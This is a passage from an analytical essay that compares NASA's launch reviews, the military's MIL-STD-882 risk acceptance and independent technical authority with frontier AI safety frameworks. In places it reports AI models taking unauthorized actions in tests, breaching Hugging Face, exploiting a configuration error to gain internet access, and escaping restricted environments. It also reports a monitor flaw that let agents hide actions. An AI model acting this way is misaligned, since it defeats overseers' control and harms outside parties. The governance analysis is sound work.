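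Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that they had been expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. A normal readiness review instead requires proof that launching is safe. The reversal mattered so much because nobody had flown the boosters near freezing, so Thiokol could not prove either that the joint would fail or that it would hold. Under the usual burden of proof, that uncertainty would have been enough to stop the launch.

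The earlier reviews had also failed. Mulloy had placed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985 because of O-ring erosion, then waived it for each flight that followed. NASA completed every step of its process, including the certificates, reviews, waivers and poll, but the senior managers who gave the final approval for Challenger knew about neither the constraint nor the engineers' objections.

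### The gate in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice puts the burden of proof back on those who want to proceed. Under Measure 4.2, signatories develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks (the EU's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models) are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably will be soon, the developer must act before proceeding. It can add safeguards, restrict or delay the release, or withdraw a model already on sale, and it then reassesses the risks.

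Because the measure covers development and use, a company cannot avoid it by keeping a model in-house. But it is much less precise than a launch commit criterion. The developer uses its own tiers and safety margin to define what is acceptable, then decides whether its model qualifies. A launch rule written the same way would bar a launch if the team considered the weather unacceptable. Such a rule would have some value because the team would have to record its reasons and a regulator could challenge them. But on a day like May 27, 2020, people who wanted to launch could easily have argued that the weather was acceptable.

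### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause training came closer to a launch commit criterion because it tied an action to a test result, so staff knew in advance what the company would have to do if the result was bad. The test was the weak point, for the same reasons that ended the sixfold buffer.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause. Its announcement discussed the policy's successes and failures at length but did not mention the pause, so readers had to compare the old and new texts to see that the commitment was gone. The company wrote that the ambiguity of its thresholds made a weak case for action by other companies and governments, that governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the protections for later levels alone. As an example, it cited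 a report by the research institute RAND, which judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the later protections loosely enough to meet easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security and other protections, and publicly grades its own progress. The goals are explicitly not hard commitments, so in NASA's terms they are open items that do not have to be closed before launch.

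Ambiguity is the least persuasive reason for the change. Readiness reviews are largely for dealing with ambiguous evidence, and the normal response is to wait. Anthropic had itself followed that principle when it activated safeguards without proof that its models needed them. A better argument is that if one developer pauses alone, less careful rivals set the pace. Scrubbing a NASA launch removes the hazard because the rocket stays on the ground, but a pause by one AI developer removes only part of the hazard.

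Even so, the replacement has a drawback besides the bad example that worried GovAI's analysts. Anthropic's remaining commitment to delay depends partly on what competitors have or will soon have, which the company cannot determine by testing its own model. It has to estimate its rivals' progress from outside, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that they are close behind.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks that summer after two incidents, including one in which a model took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that such pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of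 ad hoc decisions. The same distinction could apply to Challenger, since people could predict NASA's response to crosswinds, but its response to the cold depended on who was on the call.

### OpenAI's training hold

In its decisions about its model Astra, OpenAI initially put the burden of proof where it belongs, on showing that the model was safe. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced on August 7, 2026, that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in the model and was slowing it down. Thiokol's engineers were in a similar position on the eve of the Challenger launch. They could not rule out a failure, but their managers treated that uncertainty as permission to launch.

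In a fuller announcement on August 18, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the evidence about Astra and the breach of Hugging Face, and said rapid progress in its internal research had made the work more urgent. Immediately after the breach, it had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon allowed code to run again under tighter restrictions, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and rewards it for success, on its latest models intended for release.

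By August 18, some Astra training and testing had resumed after meeting the new security requirements. Many other Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety research would move first. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

Before ordinary jobs could restart, code written by a model had to run in stronger isolation, and the network had to be built so that one break-in would not by itself open a path to the internet or to other internal systems. Automated monitors also had to watch the riskier training and tests. OpenAI adopted a rule for stopping work in progress that closely resembles a countdown hold. If the monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

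Before the largest run, OpenAI said it would use smaller training runs to study the model's behavior, check that the safeguards worked, and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" (alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend). The announcement gives no test score, deadline or named decision-maker. A numerical limit comparable to 1,500 volts per meter may be unrealistic, since nobody can measure alignment on such a scale. But the company could have listed the tests and described a result that would keep the run on hold. Without that information, outsiders who learn that the run has started cannot tell whether the evidence improved or the company became less patient.

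In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework because signs from upcoming models required an approach beyond the current version. It does not seem to have released a revision by early December. On September 1, it rated Astra as Critical under the existing framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with the EU's AI Act, was already in use before the hold.

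By late September, OpenAI had again paused training of its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and restarted training on October 1 without internet access. Internal use of the models also resumed, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Reuters did not report whether the restart included the large run held in August.

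Testing a fix by attacking it is a good way to close an open item, but OpenAI found the flaws, fixed them and approved the result itself. In a separate pilot review, METR and the safety organization Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters noted that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

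OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of the model, that month because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Beaumont reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. Unlike Thiokol's managers, OpenAI listened to the concerns its researchers raised. But it did not publish its standard for release, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

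### Where the launch moment lies

A shuttle launch had an obvious point of no return. Once the solid boosters ignited, nobody could shut them down, and the reviews, polls and limits all came before that moment. An AI model has no single equivalent. It may run code during training, then be used by the company's engineers for weeks or months, then go to outside testers and finally to the public. The developer may keep changing it after release.

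Many safety checks come before public release, which can be too late. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company reported that outsiders had finished their safety tests only after the model was in broad internal use. Another reported that the outside tests for scheming, cyberattacks and awareness of being tested were finished before broad internal use, but not all the other outside tests were. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so a pre-release review would have come too late to prevent the breach.

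Internal use may become even more important. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who described the models as difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit only through particular products.

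Keeping a model inside the company would protect the public from misuse by customers, but the model would never reach a release review, even though it might be doing the company's most sensitive work. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. OpenAI's framework covers development only once a model is Critical. Some of the employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. An internal decision protects them less against that than a public release would, because fewer outsiders would know a decision had been made.

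It makes more sense to put a gate at each point where a model gains access to something new. The first would come before a model can run code or use tools in training, and later ones before wide internal use, before outside access and before the developer publishes the weights. Publishing the weights is the step most like igniting the boosters, because other people can copy them and the developer can't get them back. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can restrict it or switch it off, though it can't undo harm already done.

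Developers also need a rule for when an updated model requires a new review. NASA held a readiness review for every shuttle flight, even when the orbiter had landed safely many times, because the payload, repairs and weather were different each time. A developer cannot repeat its full assessment for every small correction to a model, but it can decide beforehand which changes require a new review, such as new tools, much longer working time or a large gain on a dangerous task. The EU Code takes roughly this approach. It requires signatories to revisit their reasoning when a change materially undermines it and, in most cases, to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

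### What a delay costs

Scrubbing the launch of a fueled shuttle cost NASA roughly a million dollars, mostly for lost propellant and overtime, and often delayed the flight by a day or two. Some delays were far more expensive. In December 2015 NASA called off the upcoming launch of InSight, a Mars lander, because of a leak in its main instrument. Earth and Mars line up for the trip only about every 26 months, so the mission left in 2018, at an added cost of about $150 million. NASA could still fly the mission then, and no competitor had taken InSight's place.

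The direct costs of OpenAI's response to the breach were about the same as those of several scrubbed launches. Experts estimated the computing cost of the investigation at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune (2026), excluding engineering work and continued monitoring. The financial effect of losing time to competitors is harder to estimate. At the doubling rate METR found, rivals' time horizons grow by about 9 percent during a two-week pause and about 80 percent during a three-month one. A leading company can absorb a two-week pause, but a three-month pause could put it behind, and as Nolan pointed out, customers may move to a more capable product.

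NASA felt schedule pressure even without such a race. In 1986 it planned 15 shuttle flights, more than it had ever managed in a year, and it was competing with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch commercial satellites. The commission that investigated the Challenger accident listed the pressure to fly more often as a contributing cause. AI developers therefore cannot rely on conscientious reviewers alone to withstand commercial pressure. If anything, they need firmer rules than NASA had, because they have more to lose by waiting.

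Common rules would reduce the competitive disadvantage of delaying. US regulators require commercial launch companies to protect against lightning, so a company that waits for a storm to pass does not lose business to one that launches through it. In a 2026 letter, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers, along with government measures to change incentives and help monitor compliance. A shared rule would still need a criterion that outsiders can check, and OpenAI did not publish one for its largest training run.

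## Who may accept a risk: MIL-STD-882 and AI risk tiers

In the US military, a named official has to accept any risk that remains when a program goes ahead. Programs rate those risks with MIL-STD-882, a standard for finding and reducing hazards in weapons and other military equipment. The current edition, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate official is "willing to accept without additional mitigation". The definition contains no number, so whether a risk is acceptable depends heavily on who the official is. More serious risks have to be accepted by more senior officials.

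### Rating a hazard

Engineers first rate the severity of the mishap that a hazard could cause. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could kill or totally and permanently disable someone, do significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. It is Critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in the hospital, or cost at least $1 million. It is Marginal if it could make someone miss a day of work or cost at least $100,000, and anything less is Negligible.

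They then rate how likely the mishap is. The standard describes each level in words, and an optional appendix gives numerical bands as an example. Severity and probability together determine the risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
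| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. No amount of training or warning can earn that rating.

A probability is meaningful only for a stated amount of exposure, such as one flight hour, one missile firing or the life of one vehicle, and the choice of exposure can change the risk rating. If an aircraft has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal failure per flight hour, the hazard is Remote and the risk is Serious. Over a service life of 5,000 hours, the same aircraft has about a 39 percent chance of that failure, so the hazard is Frequent and the risk is High. Programs must document the numerical definitions they use, which lets a reviewer see which exposure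 they chose.

Engineers then try to reduce the risk in a fixed order of preference. The best option is a design without the hazard. If that isn't feasible, they change the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe, then add devices that interrupt it, then add warnings. Signs, procedures, training and protective clothing come last because they depend on people using them correctly. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programs should avoid relying on these measures alone.

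### The ladder of signatures

Air Force slides published by NDIA (2015), a defense industry association, quote the Pentagon's acquisition instruction of that year on who may accept each level of risk. The program manager accepts Medium and Low risks. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programs, accepts Serious ones. The component acquisition executive, the top buying official of a service such as the Army, accepts High risks. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) later absorbed the part of the instruction that contained these rules. The Air Force has since renamed its program executive officers portfolio acquisition executives.

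For Serious and High risks, a representative of the people who will use the equipment must formally agree before the risk is accepted. The representative must be equal in rank to the accepting official, so that the official cannot simply overrule someone junior. According to another set of NDIA slides, this agreement counts as a recommendation, and the official can still refuse the risk. Since March 2007, according to NDIA, someone has had to accept a risk before any people are exposed to it, including the crews who test an unfinished design.

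All three accepting officials belong to the organization that is buying the equipment, and the program manager answers for its cost and schedule, so the decision stays with people who want the project to succeed. But the standard sends larger risks to officials who also oversee other projects, and it gives the people in danger a say. The Air Force's current reforms could weaken some of that separation. A spokesperson complained to Breaking Defense (2026) that portfolio heads are responsible for results but do not directly control staffing, contracting and airworthiness. If the reforms gave them control of airworthiness, the official who accepts a Serious risk would also be in charge of the engineers who judge whether the aircraft is fit to fly.

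### One hazard, three signatures

Suppose the Army is developing a crewed vehicle with a large lithium battery, and the hazard is a fire that spreads to the crew compartment. (The numbers are invented.) The fire could kill someone, so its severity is Catastrophic. Tests suggest a 1 in 200 chance of such a fire over the life of one vehicle, so its probability is Occasional. That combination makes the risk High, and the Army's acquisition executive would have to accept it, with the agreement of a user representative of the same rank.

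The program could train crews to get out quickly, but the standard discourages relying on training alone when people could die, so engineers install an automatic extinguisher and a device that disconnects a failing cell. In new tests, the estimated chance of a fatal fire is 1 in 5,000, which the standard classifies as Remote. The risk is now Serious, so the program executive officer can accept it, again with the user representative's agreement.

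The engineers then switch to a less flammable battery, and the estimate falls to 1 in 2 million. This is Improbable, so the risk is Medium, and the program manager can accept it without the user representative. The risk can't fall to Low while a fire could still kill someone. To get rid of the rating, the engineers would have to remove the battery.

The broad bands group together some very different risks. If the Army buys 500 vehicles, a 1 in 5,000 risk per vehicle means roughly a 10 percent chance of at least one fatal fire in the fleet. That chance is about 39 percent at the top of the Remote band and 0.05 percent at the bottom, but the same official accepts the risk in both cases. The final step also gives program managers an incentive to get the estimate below one in a million, because they then no longer have to ask anyone else.

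### NASA's odds of losing a shuttle

Feynman wrote in his appendix to the Challenger report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The official responsible for public safety at the launch site had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 4 percent. Many were early flights of new designs, so he thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and a little under 1 in 100 was possible with special care. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew. They argued that because the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They were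 using how safe the shuttle needed to be as an estimate of how safe it was. By the end of the program in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

On the MIL-STD-882 matrix, a 1 in 100 chance per flight of losing the crew is a High risk, while a 1 in 100,000 chance is a Serious one. Under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, the decision would have gone to a lower official. Aerospace had far more failure data than AI developers have, and its managers could still be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand.

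### Where the severity scale stops

Because the Catastrophic category begins at one death or $10 million, the matrix gives the same severity to one pilot's death and the loss of a civilization. This matters little for most military equipment, since a faulty vehicle mainly endangers its crew and the people nearby, and the Pentagon has additional safety rules for nuclear weapons. For frontier AI, the scale does not distinguish among the much larger harms that are the main concern. OpenAI defines severe harm in its Preparedness Framework as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework, the document for regulators, has a lower threshold that includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.

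A program may tailor the matrix with formal approval, so it could easily add columns for larger disasters, but filling them in would be harder. The present matrix rates a one-in-a-million chance of a single death at the border between Medium and Serious. For an event that kills 10,000 people, the chance would have to be 1 in 10 billion to give the same expected number of deaths, and no AI developer could show that a risk was that small.

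The standard also covers only accidents, since it defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional harm. Many AI tiers are meant to address intentional harm, such as a terrorist using a model to make a weapon.

### Software without a failure rate

The Department of Defense does not rely on probability alone even for ordinary software. Its standard calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine and rules out basing it on historical data. A metal part wears out at a rate that engineers can measure across thousands of copies, but each program is different, and a flaw in it may stay hidden until one unusual input triggers it. The standard therefore rates software by how bad a failure could be and how much control the software has. For a function whose failure could be Catastrophic, the five control categories lead to the following work:

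| Control category | What the software does | Required work |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no planned way to step in before a mishap | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls the equipment, but independent protections have time to act | The same |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent protections | The same, without the code analysis |
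| Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator acting on it | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
| No safety impact | Has no role in safety | None |

If the team leaves out any of this work, the risk rating goes up. For software in either of the first two rows, the program must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The program manager must then either pay for the missing work or ask the highest acceptance authority to accept a High risk. A lack of evidence therefore counts against the software. Thiokol's managers reversed this burden of proof before the Challenger launch.

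This rule would be severe if applied to a frontier model. For example, an AI agent might control a chemical plant with nobody able to stop it in time. Engineers could not finish the required analysis, because they can't review the billions of numbers in a trained model as they would review lines of code. Even if the agent did well in tests, its risk would be rated High, and the decision to accept it would go to the most senior official.

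### What AI tiers measure

AI developers' tiers also leave out probability. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry when it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats, compared with what they could do using 2021 tools. It reaches the Critical level when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. Both levels are defined by what the model can do, without regard to how likely someone is to use it that way.

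In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of its four risk categories, and considers the scale and probability of harm when judging residual risk. But it publishes no probabilities, and its second and third tiers for biology and cyberattacks closely follow the High and Critical definitions. An outsider can see which abilities put a model in a tier but not how likely OpenAI thinks a disaster is.

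Google came closer to a severity scale in April 2026, when it introduced Tracked Capability Levels. These sit below its Critical Capability Levels and cover harm that would be significant but not severe. For biological, chemical and nuclear threats, both levels concern help to people with low to medium resources, but they differ in how much harm could follow. Google gives no number of deaths for either level.

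The EU Code's tiers are also based on capabilities. Companies may add risk estimates and a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave, but they don't have to, so a company can satisfy this part of the Code without stating a probability of harm.

In their April 2026 review of open problems, Ziosi and colleagues contrast capability thresholds with the risk limits used in nuclear power. British regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A capability threshold mostly captures whether a harm is possible and often leaves out conditions outside the model. Suppose two countries have access to the same model, but suppliers in only one of them check who is ordering dangerous DNA sequences. The risk is higher in the country without those checks, even though the model is equally capable in both.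 The review warns that unless thresholds are linked to specific harms, developers will find it harder to justify their safeguards or decide how strong to make them.

The review also finds that capability tiers are poorly suited to risks that performance tests do not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights. A model could treat job applicants unfairly at any level of scientific ability.

### Who signs at OpenAI and Google

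At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on release and accepts the residual risk. The company's Safety Advisory Group first reviews two reports, one on the model's capabilities and one on how harm could still occur, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or call for stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

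The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair. It can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". One of the board's committees can review the decision, and the full board may reverse it.

OpenAI thus sends its largest risks to its most senior executive, as MIL-STD-882 does. But the chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue and its race with competitors, and in that respect resembles a program manager, who may accept only Medium and Low risks. OpenAI's framework also has only one level of authority, so the same person can accept the risk of a High or a Critical model, and a designee need not be more senior to accept the risk of a Critical one. The framework has no equivalent of the user representative, although the people a misused model would endanger are mostly outside the company.

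The 2025 framework did not yet define adequate safeguards for Critical models. It called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified them, and the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI had apparently not published that update when it released Astra, its first Critical model. The framework named an official to accept the risk but gave no standard for when to accept it.

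Google gives more detail about the decision and less about who makes it. If a model reaches none of the company's capability levels, Google deems the risk acceptable. If the model reaches a level for misuse, Google must judge that security is adequate and that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to "an acceptable level", considering how well they work, how widely it will release the model and how often people have attempted similar misuse. The "appropriate governance function" decides, which could be a committee of senior executives or a product team's own reviewers.

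Google's rules on timing are also looser than the military's. Google's judgment about misuse safeguards applies only to releases outside the company. For risks from automated AI research and misaligned models, the judgment also covers high-risk uses inside Google, such as building security systems, but not further development. The Pentagon requires officials to accept a risk before test crews are exposed to it. OpenAI's Hugging Face breach also happened during testing, and it affected people outside the company.

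The EU Code encourages companies to assign risk ownership to executives who also run activities such as research and product development, and doing so can partly meet its rule on responsibilities. This makes sense because those executives can change the product, and they should not be able to leave safety to another department. The military ladder uses the same principle for small risks. For larger ones, it adds a more senior official and a representative of the people exposed, whereas the Code separately requires oversight and assurance.

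### When a rival changes the answer

OpenAI and Google both let other companies' models affect what risks they accept. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and conclude that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

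When Google judges the risk of misuse, it considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models, among other factors. If a similar model is already available with few protections, releasing another probably adds little risk. Google may also accept weaker security than it recommends if its protections match those on comparable models. For AI research and misalignment, however, its list of considerations for deployment safeguards doesn't include rivals. This makes sense because a competitor's unsafe model doesn't make Google's model safer to use internally.

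The argument for counting only added risk works for a single release. Suppose a rival's unprotected model has created a 2 percent yearly chance of some disaster, and Google's model would raise it to 2.1 percent. Strong safeguards on Google's model could prevent only the added 0.1 percentage points, and they might keep legitimate researchers from using it. But if Google released the model without them, people would face a 2.1 percent risk that no one had accepted on their behalf.

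Repeated releases make this worse by causing risk creep, which the Frontier Model Forum concedes. If each release adds 10 percent to the risk left by the previous one, ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6. Ziosi and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. They also find that companies measure increases against different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model and competitors' models, so two companies can both report a small increase and mean different things.

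Safety engineers have long compared new systems with existing ones. European transport regulation uses a principle called GAMAB, from its French initials, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. Under the AI clauses, however, the comparison may be with a competitor's model that has poor safeguards, so the required level of safety can fall as well as rise.

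MIL-STD-882 has no such clause. An enemy's new missile might persuade an acquisition executive to accept a High risk to field a defense sooner, but the risk would still be rated High, and a permanent record would show that the executive accepted it. Under the AI clauses, a rival's release can reduce the safeguards a company requires or the risk it believes it is adding.

### The case for capability tiers

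The case for capability tiers is strong when no failure rates exist. Developers can test a model's abilities before release, but they could learn the frequency of AI-assisted biological attacks only from actual attacks. Tiers also let people agree on what to do when they disagree about the odds. One expert might put the yearly chance of an attack at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, but both can check whether a model passes a test and agree that a model that passes needs better security.

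A risk score could also do harm if people trusted it too much. Ziosi and colleagues note that such scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, as NASA's estimate for the shuttle did. The Pentagon's treatment of software is the best precedent for AI risk tiers because, like them, it bases the amount of safety work on what the software could do and how much harm could result.

Some researchers are trying to connect a model's capabilities with the probability of harm. One method the review describes breaks an attack into steps, estimates the chance of success at each without AI, and then uses test results and other indicators to estimate how much a model would help. Researchers have applied it to nine models of cybersecurity risk. For example, a hypothetical attack with three steps, whose success rates are 50, 10 and 40 percent, has a 2 percent chance of success overall.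 If a model raises the middle rate to 50 percent, the overall chance becomes 10 percent. The calculation shows which step most needs a safeguard, even if the total is unreliable. The total could be wrong by a factor of eight if each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of two.

The software precedent supports using tiers to decide how much protection and testing a model needs, but not to decide whether its risk is acceptable. The Department of Defense specifies that its software table is not an assessment of risk. After engineers have done the required work, an official still has to accept whatever risk is left. Under Google's rule, a model below every capability level is acceptable without that step, and the rule is reliable only if the tests placed the model correctly.

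Such a rule would be safer with the military penalty for missing evidence. A developer that had not tested a model thoroughly would have to treat it as belonging to the next tier up. OpenAI already does something similar when it treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule that out. But it doesn't require more senior approval for each higher level of risk. If a company's chief executive already accepts High risks, there is no more senior manager to accept Critical ones, so the board or someone outside the company would have to.

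## Independent technical authority and outside review

An independent technical authority is a body outside a project's chain of command that controls the technical requirements and any waivers from them. A project manager who wants to relax a safety rule needs approval from someone who isn't responsible for the schedule. The US Navy had worked this way for decades before NASA did. NASA set up its own version after losing a second space shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and redesigned it about two years later.

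### The foam that hit Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing, damaging its heat protection. When the shuttle returned on February 1, hot gas entered the wing and Columbia broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years before the Columbia accident, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem because the shuttles kept landing safely, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). In October 2002, foam hit a booster on another shuttle. It came from the same part of the tank as the foam that later struck Columbia. At the readiness review for the next flight, managers repeated their earlier reasons for accepting foam loss, and nobody pressed them on why the foam had come off. That flight went well, and the October strike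 did not come up at Columbia's review. While Columbia was in orbit, the chair of the team managing the mission looked up the reasoning for accepting foam loss and called it "lousy" in an email.

Engineers who studied the foam strike during the flight asked for images of the shuttle, but managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the wing was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it, much as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger would fail. They relied on a computer model called Crater, although the foam was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Their first briefing took 40 minutes, but it was cut to three minutes for senior managers.

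NASA was also under pressure to launch a connecting module for the International Space Station by February 2004, and a long halt to fix the foam would have threatened that date.

Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam but said little. The investigators attributed this largely to how NASA organized and paid for safety work. The shuttle program bought safety services from NASA's field centers, so it funded the people who checked it. The program manager had a safety staff of one. At the Johnson Space Center, the official who advised the program on safety also ran a safety review of the program for headquarters, which meant assessing his own work.

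NASA had also granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 critical items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

Outside reviewers had warned NASA about this arrangement several times. After Challenger, the presidential commission asked for a safety office with direct authority and enough staff of its own. NASA created an office at headquarters but left safety work elsewhere dependent on the programs' money. Congress's auditors criticized this funding in 1990, and a review team found in 1999 that the safety organization was still not independent enough. In 2002, a task force suggested giving an independent safety group one of three "keys" to the certificate of flight readiness, so that it could stop any launch, but no such group had a key when Columbia launched on its last flight.

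### The powers the investigators wanted

The investigators recommended an authority that would write the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to grant waivers from them. It would own the hazard reports and the analyses of how parts could fail, and would look for dangers that arose when systems interacted. It would track trends in risk, decide which events counted as anomalies, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

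The power to define an anomaly might have mattered most for Columbia. The shuttle's specifications prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could hit the orbiter. After the October strike, the shuttle program decided how seriously to take the violation, and it kept flying. Under the proposal, people with no launch date to meet would have made that decision.

An organization also has more power when it owns a requirement than when it only inspects for compliance. An inspector can report that a tank sheds foam, and the manager can acknowledge the report and launch anyway. If the inspector's organization owns the debris rule, the manager needs its agreement before launching.

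The Columbia Accident Investigation Board based its proposal on three organizations. Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, and its director serves for at least eight years. Under SUBSAFE, which the Navy set up after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, program managers cannot adjust safety requirements without approval from both the requirements' owners and the group that verifies compliance. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks military space launches for the Air Force, had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. It ended each review with a letter stating whether the rocket was ready.

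The investigators reported that launches with the Aerospace Corporation's involvement failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The comparison is encouraging, but it can't show how much of the difference came from the reviews, because the two groups also flew different rockets for different customers. The Navy's record has a similar limitation, because its reactor program had one owner, a small number of designs and decades of experience with them.

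### NASA's first version and its weak points

In 2004 NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, chose Walter Cantrell, a retired rear admiral, to help establish the independent technical authority. SpaceNews reported that O'Keefe called the authority "one of the most difficult" of the investigators' organizational recommendations.

NASA gave the authority to individual experts called technical warrant holders. Some were responsible for a system, such as the orbiter, and others for a discipline across the agency. They set technical requirements and approved or refused waivers. Headquarters paid for their work from a general fund, and they did not report to program managers. On questions of human safety, their authority equaled a program manager's, and either side could take a disagreement to headquarters.

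NASA then asked Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her group to assess the risks of the new authority itself. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) identified four general ways the authority could go wrong. It could approve something unsafe, block something safe, take too long to decide, or decide well without affecting what engineers built and flew. Applying these to each part of NASA's organization produced a list of 250 risks. Blocking safe work counted as a risk because an authority that does it too often loses the support it depends on.

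The group also built a computer simulation of the shuttle program, including its budgets, staff, launch rate and response to incidents. It ran the simulation 200 times, randomly varying features of the authority by up to 30 percent. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority stayed influential and risk stayed low for a long time. Even in those runs, the authority's influence slowly declined, because success made safety look like a solved problem and managers moved resources elsewhere.

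In the remaining runs, the authority gained influence quickly and then lost it, partly because of a backlog. As incidents accumulated, investigators cut corners, their fixes became less effective and more incidents followed. Eventually the overwhelmed staff issued large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttles flying, and accidents became frequent.

The proportion of good runs depends on the simulation's assumptions, which came from NASA's plan, published accounts, interviews and Leveson's long experience with the agency, so it is not a forecast. The results about warning signs are more useful. A rise in waivers became noticeable only once risk was already increasing rapidly, while the number of incidents under investigation changed sooner. The group also suggested watching whether the authority could keep recruiting the best engineers, since people inside an organization know which jobs carry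 influence.

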